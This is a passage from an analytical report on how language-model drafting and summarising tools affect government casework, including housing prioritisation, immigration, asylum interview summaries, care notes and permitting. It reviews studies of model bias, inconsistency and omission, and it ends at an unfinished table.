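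A city's purchase of a model would have determined which household its drafts favored, without a vote or a memo on the question. Drafts from GPT-3.5 Turbo would have favored the household at higher risk, while drafts from any of the other seven models would have favored the one at lower risk.

The researchers then used vulnerability assessments from 2021 to 2024 to rank whole groups of households. Because these records were confidential, they kept them off the cloud and could use only small models that ran on their own machines, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model compared about 40 percent of the possible pairs, and an algorithm combined the results into a ranking. They did this twice per model and compared the rankings with two official scores: the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that measures vulnerability, and the RMFS, which measures risk and medical frailty. In the table, 1 means an identical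 order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Two numbers in a cell are the results of the model's two runs.

| Group | Households | Llama, run 1 against run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 against run 2 | Llama against VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek against VI-SPDAT | Llama against RMFS | DeepSeek against RMFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 | −0.01, 0.12 | 0.16, 0.15 |
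| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.09, −0.01 | 0.12, 0.08 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 | −0.02, −0.03 | 0.07, 0.03 |

The weak match with the official vulnerability scores could have arisen without any mistake by the model. The researchers asked which household to prioritize for transitional housing and never mentioned vulnerability, so a model could have favored households likely to do well. The disagreement between runs is a more serious problem, because no principle explains why the same file should be ranked differently the second time. When the researchers looked for the answers that drove Llama's rankings of families, living in a car had opposite effects in the two runs. Blank answers on the questionnaire also affected some of the rankings.

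The study also compared the rankings with caseworkers' decisions. It measured how often a household that received intensive housing help ranked above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT reached 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52, though the margins of error for the VI-SPDAT and Llama overlap. For families and young people, no ranking, including the official ones, exceeded 0.57. Who gets housed depends heavily on what housing is available that week, and caseworkers were clearly not just following the scores.

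All these models are old, with the newest dating from early 2025, and the two that produced the rankings were small even then. The closest study to a replication is *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, June 2026), which returned to the same records with a new prompt. The prompt defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even if it received help now. It also asked for a short reason and allowed ties, and the team set the temperature close to zero.

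Agreement between runs rose sharply, to a Kendall's tau of 0.85 to 0.93, which means that two runs put roughly 92 to 97 percent of pairs in the same order. Both studies used Llama 3 8B, so a better model cannot explain its improvement. But the team changed several things at once, so the definition may explain only part of the improvement. Within each run, the model still contradicted itself in about 2 to 5 percent of trios, preferring household A to B, B to C, and C to A.

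The new study did not compare the rankings with the official scores again. Pokharel and colleagues also point out that their measures cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. The study does suggest that even a small model can apply a criterion fairly steadily once somebody supplies one. The person who supplies it has made a contestable policy choice, since "likely to need help again" is only one meaning of "vulnerable".

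### Immigration and other gatekeeping

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a US immigration officer and choose between two applicants, 10,000 times each. The profiles came from an earlier experiment with human participants and differed in nine respects, including job plans, education and country of origin. Mao and Zhao asked the models which case was "better for admission" without giving them a legal test, so the models had to use their own.

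People and models both gave the most weight to job plans, but they differed over applicants who had once entered the country without authorization. Other things being equal, human participants were about 29 percent less likely to choose such an applicant, and GPT-3.5 was about 35 percent less likely. GPT-4 almost never chose one. An office that upgraded from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 could have turned past unauthorized entry from a drawback into something close to a ban. Mao and Zhao also report nationality bias in the models. They asked the models to explain their choices, but these explanations are also generated text and may not describe what produced the choices.

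AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, tested a setting further from government. They had five models play a professor who could send an article, a dataset or a CV to only one of two people, one from a richer "Global North" country and one from the Global South. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the South 87 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 80 percent and GPT-4o 75 percent. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so 30 percent of the time and Gemma 3n 15 percent. The large models mostly favored low-income countries rather than the South as such.

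Some of these choices reflected the order in which the prompt listed people rather than a value. When Llama handled requests for articles, it picked the person from the South in 71 to 87 percent of cases if the prompt listed that person first, and in 7 to 14 percent if it listed them second. An agency would have to test for this kind of default, because nobody would think to argue about it.

In a pilot, the same five models received one request at a time and approved every one, regardless of country. The preferences appeared only when the researchers forced the models to choose between requests. The results are therefore more relevant to housing, where households compete for limited places, than to the packer's claim, which can be approved without refusing anyone else's. The immigration experiment has the same limitation, because an officer normally judges each applicant against a rule rather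 than against other applicants.

Neither experiment included a supervising official, so they show what a draft might propose but not what an officer would sign. An officer reviewing the draft might remove a crude nationality preference, which they would recognize as discrimination. They seem less likely to remove an extra emphasis on job plans, which most officers would find reasonable.

### The case for a shared default

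Officials who work without a model also have defaults, and these vary between officials. Mao and Zhao cite research finding that immigration officers apply their discretion inconsistently and that emotions and stereotypes influence them. Supporters of drafting tools can fairly argue that a claimant's penalty should not depend on which official handles the case.

How officials use their discretion may also depend on the day. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, examined how often St. Louis caseworkers departed from their usual way of assigning homeless households between 2008 and 2014. The odds of a departure were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24 percent lower at weekends. Households that wait through a weekend may arrive in worse shape, which could explain part of the difference, and the figures compare days rather than individual caseworkers.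 But if the cases were alike, a family's chance of an exception depended on the day of the week.

A shared draft can narrow such differences, and a little arithmetic shows the price. Suppose officers working alone would impose *m* weeks on average, with a spread (standard deviation) of *s*. They all receive a draft that proposes *d* weeks, and each moves a share *w* of the way from their own figure toward it. Then

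new spread = (1 − *w*) × *s*

new average = *m* + *w* × (*d* − *m*).

If officers' penalties average five weeks with a spread of three, and each officer moves halfway towards a draft that proposes eight, the spread falls to 1.5 weeks and the average rises to 6.5, so penalties become more equal but also harsher. Only a draft that proposes five weeks would narrow the spread without changing the average. If the model's proposal varies from run to run with a spread of three weeks, the officers' spread falls only to about 2.1.

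Equal treatment is therefore a good reason to give officers a common starting point, but it gives little reason to accept whatever figure the model produces, because the agency could choose one itself, publish it and explain it.

A shared default also makes repeated mistakes harder to notice. If one officer in ten rejects childcare as a reason to quit, that officer's decisions stand out from the other nine's, but if every office uses a draft with the same rejection, there are no differing decisions to expose the mistake. Pokharel and colleagues cite the argument that arbitrary treatment becomes a moral problem precisely when one system applies it at scale.

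Disagreement among officers is also useful information. When half of them accept childcare as good cause and half do not, a manager or a tribunal can see that the guidance is vague and settle the question. Shared drafts could make the split disappear before anyone has done so. AlgorithmWatch raises a similar worry about policy advice, where apparent consensus among officials may come from similar prompts to similar chatbots.

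### When departing from the official ranking helps

The loss of individual judgment matters most where an official can see something that the rule or ranking misses. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and colleagues work out when it is worth departing from an official rule that gives each free place to the neediest household. A caseworker can override the rule when another household would benefit more, but only so many times, because places, time and managers' patience are limited.

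Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the best total result a caseworker can expect with *t* decisions left and *k* overrides in hand. The caseworker should override when the gain in the present case is at least

*V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1),

which is the value of keeping that override for later. With two decisions left and one override, this is simply the average gain to expect from the last decision, counting zero when the rule already picks the household that would benefit most.

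Suppose the rule picks that household half the time (the numbers here are invented). In one town, when it doesn't, an override gains ten extra nights in stable housing. The expected gain from waiting is five nights, so the caseworker should use the override at the first chance. In another town, an override gains one night in nine out of ten such cases and 91 nights in the tenth. The average is still ten nights and the expected gain from waiting is still five, but the caseworker should now skip the one-night cases and save the override for a 91-night case.

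Doubling the gain from every override would also double the value of waiting, so the caseworker would override just as often. The override rate depends on how the gains are distributed, especially on whether a few cases matter far more than the rest. A low rate may mean that an officer is saving overrides for emergencies or has stopped checking the drafts, and an agency that judges its staff by the rate alone can't tell which.

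The St. Louis records fit the model in one respect. When more transitional places had come free in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to depart from their usual pattern by sending a household to a shelter. Each extra place lowered the odds by about 5 percent. But any theory in which scarcity affects discretion would predict this, and the records do not include the gain from each departure. The team's earlier work, which Pokharel and colleagues summarize, offers better evidence that departures can help. In that work, caseworkers sometimes favored less vulnerable households, and those households gained more from intensive help.

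The same reasoning applies to drafts, since rewriting one leaves less time for the others. An officer with time to rewrite three drafts out of twenty should rewrite the three worst. A default that makes every claimant wait an extra week would then survive review almost every time, because no single case justifies a rewrite. This reasoning also assumes that the officer can see the gain from an override. An officer who reads only a summary may miss it if the summary leaves out the fact that makes the case unusual.

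### Buying a neutral model

Some governments now try to control a model's leanings through purchasing contracts. In the United States, President Trump has issued directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in the AI that federal agencies buy. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, has spent 2026 turning AI requirements into contract language.

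In July, *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reported that contractors had until August 3 to comment on a revised draft of the rule, which covered language models. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections, including to its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

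GSA then issued the clause as a "deviation," which lets an agency use new contract terms before it completes formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported October 1). The clause was to take effect on October 19 and included some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Earlier commenters were partly relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The Pentagon followed with a memo to its own acquisition leaders (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported October 23).

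A purchasing rule can reach the developer and the vendor, which a case officer can't do. It could discourage a company from deliberately building a political slant into a product for government. But most of the defaults that matter in casework don't obviously favor a political party. Truth-seeking helps with whether the packer asked her supervisor for day work, because that question has a true answer, but not with how long her penalty should be. A penalty of one week favors the claimant, thirteen weeks favors the fund that pays her, and no length in between is neutral.

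A condition on the model also cannot control what the agency does with it. In the refund experiment, the retrieved cases changed decisions even though the model stayed the same, and an officer's loaded question might do so too. A contract would do more for casework if it required the vendor to disclose every standing instruction, name the model version and give notice before replacing it. The agency could then run the same closed cases through both versions and compare the average penalties.

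It could also have the tool produce a draft that fills in the weeks worked and the filing date, sets out the evidence on childcare, and leaves the length of the penalty blank. The officer would then have to set the length before signing.

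## What a summary of the case keeps and leaves out

If the draft left the penalty blank, the packer's officer would have to choose the number of weeks. But the draft would still describe the packer's childcare problem, and an officer who relies on that description can consider only what the model kept from her interview.

A summary can mislead through fabrication, omission or framing. Fabrication means including something the source record does not support, such as a date nobody gave. Omission means leaving out something that matters to the decision. Framing can change the impression a summary gives even when the facts stay the same.

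Fabrication is the easiest of these errors to prove, because anyone who looks for an invented document will eventually notice that it does not exist, whereas a reader has nothing to look for when a fact is left out. In July 2026 a British judge accused the Home Office, the interior ministry, of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

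### One interview, two true summaries

Suppose the notes of the packer's phone interview record eight facts:

1. Her employer moved her to nights with ten days' notice.
2. She worked nights for five weeks before she resigned.
3. Her mother looked after her son for the first two weeks, then went back to work.
4. She rang one childminder, who did not work nights.
5. She asked her supervisor for day work twice.
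6. A colleague, whom she named, heard the second request.
7. She called in sick twice during the five weeks.
8. Her resignation letter gave "personal reasons."

One model writes: "The claimant's employer moved her to night shifts at ten days' notice. Her mother could look after her son for only two weeks. She asked twice for day work, and a colleague heard the second request."

Another summary reads: "The claimant worked night shifts for five weeks, with some help from her mother. She called in sick twice. Her resignation letter gave personal reasons."

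Every sentence in both versions is true. Each version uses four of the eight facts, and they share only the mother's help, which one presents as running out and the other as support. An officer who reads only the second version will probably find no good cause. That officer also won't know there is a witness to call, so the omission affects the investigation as well as the judgment.

People usually check a summary by comparing each sentence with the notes. Both versions pass this check, and so would a plainly worded summary of any of the 70 possible sets of four facts from the eight. To find an omission, the officer has to read all the notes and decide what matters, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Framing is even harder to catch, because the officer has to imagine how else the same fact could have been stated.

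A tool that rarely omits any given fact can still produce many incomplete summaries. Suppose a file contains ten facts that could change the outcome, and the tool keeps each one 95 percent of the time. If the omissions are independent, it will keep all ten in about 60 percent of summaries (0.95¹⁰). About four in ten will lack at least one of these facts, even if they contain no false statements.

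Summaries written by people can be just as partial as those written by a model. But an officer who receives a model's summary lacks the rough knowledge of what was left out that they would have from reading the file and summarizing it themselves.

### The same care notes for a man and a woman

Readers can rarely tell from one summary what it leaves out, so researchers use a counterfactual test, running the same case twice with one detail changed. Rickman (2025) did this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using real records of older people from a London local authority. The records contained social workers' short descriptions of each person's needs.

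Rickman started from a definition of counterfactual fairness by Kusner and colleagues. Let *A* be a person's gender, *X* everything else about them and *Ŷ* the model's output. The model treats a person of gender *a* fairly if, for every possible output *y* and any other gender *a′*,

P(*Ŷ* with *A* set to *a* = *y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*) = P(*Ŷ* with *A* set to *a′* = *y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*).

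Changing only the person's gender should leave the chance of every output the same. This is easy to check for an insurance premium but not for prose, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Rickman therefore compared features of the text, such as tone and word counts, across thousands of summaries.

To make the pairs, Rickman had Llama 3 rewrite each portrait with the gender switched, then discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. Rickman also left out portraits that would describe a different situation if the gender changed, such as those mentioning domestic violence. That left 617 pairs. Four models summarized both versions at six length settings, from 50 tokens (words or parts of words) to no limit. Two of the models, BART and T5, dated from 2019, and the other two, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, from 2024. This produced 617 × 2 × 4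 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs, although some press reports gave the number of pairs as 29,616.

Rickman then counted words on four themes. The original portraits used these words equally often for both genders, so any gap came from the summaries.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
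| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective judgments | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5 percent more words on physical health and 8 percent more on mental health for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on these themes or on any other measure.

Gemma also described men's needs more directly. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex," usually to describe a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 for women. "Despite" was more common for women, often in sentences about how well a woman managed despite her limitations. Gemma tended to open women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes...") and men's by describing the person.

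In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications." To find out whether Gemma was leaving out women's illnesses or inventing men's, Rickman searched the original portraits and their summaries for 54 medical terms, counting a term as invented if it appeared only in the summary. The four models together invented only 18 diagnoses, so the gap came mostly from omission.

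The word counts are better evidence than the paired examples. All four models write with some randomness, so two summaries of the same man could also differ, and a striking difference within a pair may be due to chance. Some examples contradict the totals. Rickman contrasts a man who is "unable" to meet his needs with a woman who "requires assistance," but overall Gemma used "require" more often for men.

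The tests of tone are less informative. Two programs that score text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men, but only by 0.007 and 0.042. Their scores also barely matched on which summaries were positive. Rickman dropped a third program because it scored the original portraits differently depending on gender. A more positive summary doesn't necessarily help a woman who needs care, since she may get less help if she appears to be coping.

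Rickman measured text, not care decisions. A social worker who has met the woman knows that she cannot climb the stairs, even if the summary omits it, though Rickman doubts that a meeting would remove the effect entirely. A 5 percent difference in health-related words would probably change nothing for most people. It matters most for people near the threshold for a service, where one missing diagnosis could decide the case.

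Llama 3 summarized these notes without a measurable gender gap, so an agency can reduce the problem by choosing its model carefully. But it should test its choice on its own kind of record, because other research cited by Rickman found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in other models when summarizing Wikipedia text. Both 2024 models were small, and far stronger ones have replaced them. Rickman published the code, so an agency can run the same test on a current model before buying it. The test would need longer files, since Rickman's portraits ran to 500 words at most and a real care record can cover decades.

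### What the Home Office's asylum tools do

The Home Office uses models on much longer records. An asylum officer must decide whether someone would be in danger if returned to their country, and much of the evidence is the person's own account in an interview. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two tools that help with this work.

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool produces a short summary of the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. The department wanted it to help officers get to know a case, or return to one, more quickly. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool. An officer asks it a question, and it finds and summarizes passages from the department's notes on conditions in each country.

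Both tools can mislead by omission. A country note might report that the police generally protect people from gangs, except in two provinces. A summary that kept only the general statement would be accurate but would badly damage a claim from one of those provinces. Many claimants do not speak English as their first language, and Open Rights Group warns in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that this increases the risk of a partial or mistaken interview summary. The group, which campaigns on digital rights and wants the tools suspended, argues that this risk exists but does not measure it.

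The Home Office tested both tools in 2024, each in two decision-making units. Some officers used the tool and a comparison group worked without it.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Officers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
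| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
| Interviews with officers | 11 | 10 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The evaluators discarded the six late survey responses about the summarizer because there were too few of them. Of the other 26 respondents, 77 percent said it helped them understand a case quickly and 65 percent wanted to keep it, but only 42 percent thought it gave the right amount of information. Twenty-three percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which is six people if that figure also comes from the 26 responses.

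The department then sampled decisions from both groups and found them similar in quality. Reviewers attributed none of the faulty decisions to the tool, and none of the officers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced them. However, officers are poorly placed to judge this, because an officer who never learned a fact cannot report that its absence changed the decision.

The quality of the sampled summaries is only partly reassuring. Technical specialists read each summary before an officer saw it, and withdrew 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. Officers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested how officers decide with summaries that an expert has already checked, whereas officers now use the tool without that check.

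The meaning of "similar quality" also depends on how good decisions are without the tool. Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, calculated in *An inspection of asylum casework* that 54 percent of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. The Home Office's own figure was 62 percent. When so many decisions already have faults, a small sample could easily miss a few more caused by the tool.

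### Where the 23 minutes come from

The department's main defense is that the summary does not replace the transcript. In *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister then responsible stated that officers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim. The department's quality reviewers also check whether the officer considered every document submitted in support of the claim. If officers follow the rule, a poor summary does little harm, because they will find any missing fact in the transcript.

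Illingworth (2026) replies in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the pilot measured the time saved on reviewing the transcript. On this argument, the tool saves time only to the extent that officers read the summary instead of the transcript.

The arithmetic supports much of this. The tool did not shorten the interviews, but it cut the time spent on the transcript by 23 minutes, or 32 percent, so officers without it must have spent about 72 minutes on the transcript and officers with it about 49.

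The figures do not prove that officers skipped the transcript. At 300 words a page and 250 words a minute, 50 pages take an hour to read, but many transcripts are presumably shorter, so 49 minutes could be enough for one full reading. Officers described the summary as a refresher, so some may have read the whole interview once and then used the summary when they would previously have gone back to the transcript.

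An officer who does that has obeyed the rule but lost a check. The first reading may come before the officer knows which points are in dispute. The second comes when the officer is writing the decision and wants to know exactly what the claimant said about, for example, the date of an arrest. If a summary replaces the second reading, the officer can notice a missing detail only by remembering it from the first.

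Memory will help some officers. In Tuckett's survey, 73 percent of officers said they always or often followed the department's "interview-decide" model, in which the person who interviews the claimant also makes the decision. Like Nevada's referees, these officers heard the evidence themselves. This advantage shrinks as the gap between interview and decision grows, and a refresher is most useful after a long gap.

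An officer could read both the transcript and the summary without checking one against the other. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the department does not require officers to verify the tools' output against the original material.

Officers also have little spare time for a check that nobody requires. In Tuckett's survey, 84 percent said senior managers prioritized the quantity of their output, and 2 percent said quality. Eighty-six percent disagreed that their targets were set at the right level. The argument from time pressure therefore fits the Home Office better than Nevada.

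The department could test its defense by recording how long officers keep the transcript open and which pages they reach, then comparing officers who have the summary with those who do not. The twenty-three minutes saved would be a gain if officers spent less time looking things up, but not if they left pages unread.

### After the rollout

The Home Office gave the policy search tool to all asylum officers in July 2025 and the interview summarizer in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Specialists no longer read every summary first. They checked 203 between April and July 2026, about 0.3 percent of the total by the group's estimate.

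Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22 percent of those 203 summaries failed. Specialists then examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15 percent of the original sample. The department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the total number of poor summaries can only be projected from an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months. If that estimate is right and the sample was typical, even the lower failure rate would mean about 10,000 poor summaries.

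Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 percent, but the pilot used a different test. In the pilot, specialists withdrew summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. Illingworth quotes the department's current rule, under which a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency with the facts. The marking form scores relevance separately, including whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary.

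This rule works much better for detecting fabrication than omission. A summary of the packer's interview could leave out the colleague who heard her request and still be consistent with the facts, and an assessor might still find it useful for orientation. The published failure rates could therefore exclude many omissions that matter to a decision.

In a better test, an experienced officer would read the transcript first, list the facts that could change the outcome, and only then open the summary to count how many of them it contained. If it contained eight out of ten, the omission rate would be 20 percent. The department could compare this rate between versions of the tool and between groups of claimants.

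Officers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in the first four months, according to Illingworth. The specialists found 45 initial failures in a sample of only 203. Officers may be noticing poor summaries without reporting them, or not noticing them at all. The low number of reports does not show which is happening, and it is not a sign that the tool works well. The claimant is the person most likely to spot a missing fact, but the department does not tell claimants that it uses the tool. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group in March 2026 concluded that the tools are probably unlawful.

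The pilot version of the summarizer also lacked references to the transcript. Its designers left them out to keep the tool simple, and the Home Office said it could revisit the choice. Some officers said they saved less time without references. It is unclear whether the department has since added them. Norris's answer in April 2026 described the tool without mentioning references, and Illingworth's criticism in October, that officers could not trace an error, relied on the pilot evaluation.

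References would help with fabrication, because an officer could click on a doubtful sentence and see whether the claimant said it. They would also help with framing, because the officer could compare the summary's wording with the claimant's. They would do little about omission, because information left out of the summary would have no link.

The policy search tool has less quality control than the summarizer. In the pilot, officers said it gave enough information and references for 82 percent of their questions. After the rollout, Tuckett found that its "effectiveness and reliability were varied." Of the 138 officers who gave a view in the inspector's survey, about half agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, and 15 percent disagreed. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing the search tool, but by August his successor, Anna Turley,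 had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network.

Tuckett also found that some officers had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in decision letters and interviews, although the department does not allow it. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. Still, the cases suggest that if the department withdrew its official tools, some officers would turn to public models, which its specialists do not check.

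So far there is little sign that the tools have sped up the system as a whole, and saving 23 minutes on a transcript may not bring a decision any sooner. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 percent. These figures don't show that the summarizer slowed officers down. The number of people waiting for a first decision had halved in the year to June, as Bot Mutiny notes, so there were fewer cases to decide, and the remaining ones may have been harder.

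The tools will probably change again soon. Open Rights Group says they run on GPT-4o. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED calls the model GPT-4 and reports that OpenAI will retire it in January. If the department has to replace the model, the results of the pilot and the 203 checks will apply to a tool that officers no longer use. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, and the borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's inspections.

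### When the model writes the notes

An asylum officer who doubts a summary can still go back to the transcript, but a social worker who uses a note-taking tool may not have one. Rickman reports that care services in Britain and the United States already use language models to turn audio transcripts of visits into case notes. If a service then deletes the recording and the transcript, the model's note becomes the source record.

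Later summaries can't restore a fact that the note leaves out, and they may leave out more. Suppose again that ten facts matter and that a model keeps each one 95 percent of the time. If the model writes the note and later summarizes it, the probability that all ten facts survive both steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A reviewer who checks the summary against the note would find only the facts lost in the second step.

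A recording also misses things that nobody says aloud. A social worker may notice that a child goes quiet when a stepfather enters, or that there is no food in the kitchen. A worker who writes the note alone has to consider what was important about the visit, but one who edits a note drafted by a model may correct the names and dates and approve it without adding such observations.

The child protection officer in Victoria had the family's details and still missed what ChatGPT had played down. But this was a single case involving a public chatbot, not a tool built for the job.

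There is still a serious case for these tools. Rickman notes that documentation takes more time than any other task in health and long-term care, and the records can be too long for anyone to read in full. People have come to harm because workers did not know what was in their own files. It is often fair to compare a model's summary with a few minutes of skimming by a tired worker, who may miss more than the model does.

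*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian study, gives some idea of what a model can find in social work notes, though the model it tested read notes and did not write them. The researchers worked with a large child welfare agency that worried it was keeping some families under supervision too long. Each family had a service plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers used Llama 3.1 to identify which of the caseworkers' later notes were relevant to those goals, and labeled the notes by hand to check its answers.

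The model could help workers follow a case's progress and notice gaps in their work. But it failed to detect developments that took social work training to recognize, and practitioners most wanted help with those. For example, a note that a father attended six anger-management sessions is easy to match to his goal of managing his anger. The only evidence of whether his children are still afraid of him may be small remarks in several notes, none of which mentions anger.

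Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a current model would probably recognize more of these patterns. But a model that misses the significance of a remark when reading a note may also leave that remark out when writing one. An agency can guard against this by keeping the recording for as long as someone could challenge the decision. It can also ask the worker to write down what worried them about the visit before the tool produces its note, and then check whether the note includes it.

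## Permit conditions, and the choice not to enforce

A summary influences what an officer believes about a case, and a draft decision also influences which outcomes the officer considers. A planner can grant a permit, refuse it or grant it with conditions. An inspector who finds a breach can give advice, issue a warning, serve a formal notice, prosecute or do nothing. A finished draft normally contains only one of these outcomes, so the officer has to think of the others without its help.

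### One bakery, 256 permits

Suppose a baker applies to turn an empty corner shop into a bakery. The ovens and an extractor fan would start at 4 a.m., and the fan would face the bedroom window of a neighbor, who objects. If the planner could lawfully attach or leave off each of eight conditions, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible permits, and more if the hours or noise limits can vary. The planner could also refuse the application.

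The council's drafting tool searches past permits for food shops and copies the conditions that recur in them: start work within three years, follow the approved plans, store waste indoors, and run no machinery before 7 a.m. The 7 a.m. rule would let the neighbor sleep, but it would ruin a bakery that has to sell bread at breakfast. A planner who started from the letter of objection might have told the baker to move the fan to the wall facing the back lane and allowed baking from 4 a.m.

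The planner keeps the standard condition instead of writing a tailored one because the draft already has a condition under "Noise," so the objection looks answered. Replacing the condition would mean studying the floor plan, asking the baker whether the fan can move, and wording the new condition clearly enough for an inspector to enforce.

Inspectors know how to enforce standard conditions, applicants can plan for them, and similar shops get similar treatment. A planner's own wording may be vague. A model could even give the planner more options if its search found the one café that had solved the same problem by moving a fan. But a search that returns the five most similar permits will probably return five with the usual hours.

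The council could instead ask for a draft that lists each objection beside the condition that addresses it and leaves a blank where no standard condition fits. The planner would then see that the neighbor's problem still needed a solution.

### Tools for environmental review

The US government is building drafting tools for much bigger projects. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as approving a mine or a power line. The fullest kind of study, an environmental impact statement, also sets out alternatives to the proposal and compares them with it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* describes a group of tools that the laboratory, part of the Department of Energy, has developed for these reviews.

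| Tool | What it does | The laboratory's own results |
|---|---|---|
| SearchNEPA and ChatNEPA | Find, summarize and compare past reviews | Efficiency gains of about 50 percent in research |
| CommentNEPA | Summarizes public comments, extracts concerns and sorts them into categories | 94 percent less time on average, with sorting "generally similar" to that of experts |
| WriteNEPA | Extracts information from chosen sources, drafts sections and checks them against authorized sources | Up to about 15 percent less time to draft a section |

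The laboratory does not claim that any of these tools decides whether a project meets the permit rules or proposes permit conditions. The tools could still affect conditions, because a review identifies the harms that conditions are meant to reduce. The results mostly measure time, and they come from the tools' developer, which is looking for commercial partners.

The biggest saving is in handling public comments, which is also where an agency learns about problems like the baker's fan. CommentNEPA processes more than 2,500 comments an hour. Suppose a parent writes that trucks would pass the school gate just as children arrive. The tool may correctly sort this under "traffic," but if a summary of the traffic comments leaves out the timing, an official who reads only the summary could set a general speed limit instead of banning trucks when children arrive. Agreement with experts about the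 category doesn't show whether the summary includes that detail.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked with OpenAI on a drafting test called DraftNEPABench. The laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes 102 tasks that 19 experts built from 19 agencies' published impact statements. Coding agents, which are models that can search files and revise their work in steps, had to write subsections from detailed instructions and reference documents. Anurag Acharya, who led the research, called the results promising but said that the systems "still require human oversight."

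These tasks test whether an agent can write a section that an agency has already planned. They are less useful for testing whether the agent would notice a reasonable alternative that the agency had overlooked. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024), an earlier test, included questions about alternatives, such as why an agency had not considered a particular one. But it drew its questions from excerpts of finished statements, so it too tested how well models understand choices officials have already made.

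The search tool may do more to widen the range of options. It covers more than 140,000 documents. *AI is entering federal permitting: public oversight must keep up*, a response from campaigners, accepts that easier searching could help advocates and the public understand past decisions. A town worried about trucks could look for a project where an agency had restricted them and ask for the same condition.

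### When leniency takes more work

Once the bakery opens, an inspector has to decide what to do if the baker breaks a condition. Suppose the permit bans running the fan before 7 a.m. and the inspector hears it at 6:40 a.m. on a public holiday. She might speak to the baker informally or do nothing. Either is a lawful decision if her agency leaves the choice to her, but it usually produces no document. A formal notice, by contrast, has to describe the breach, cite a legal basis and set a deadline.

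Inspectors who write their own notices therefore find it easy to be lenient. A tool that drafts a notice for every breach it detects can reverse this, especially if the inspector has to give a reason for closing a draft without sending it. The times below are invented.

| Response to one breach | Minutes without the tool | Minutes with the tool |
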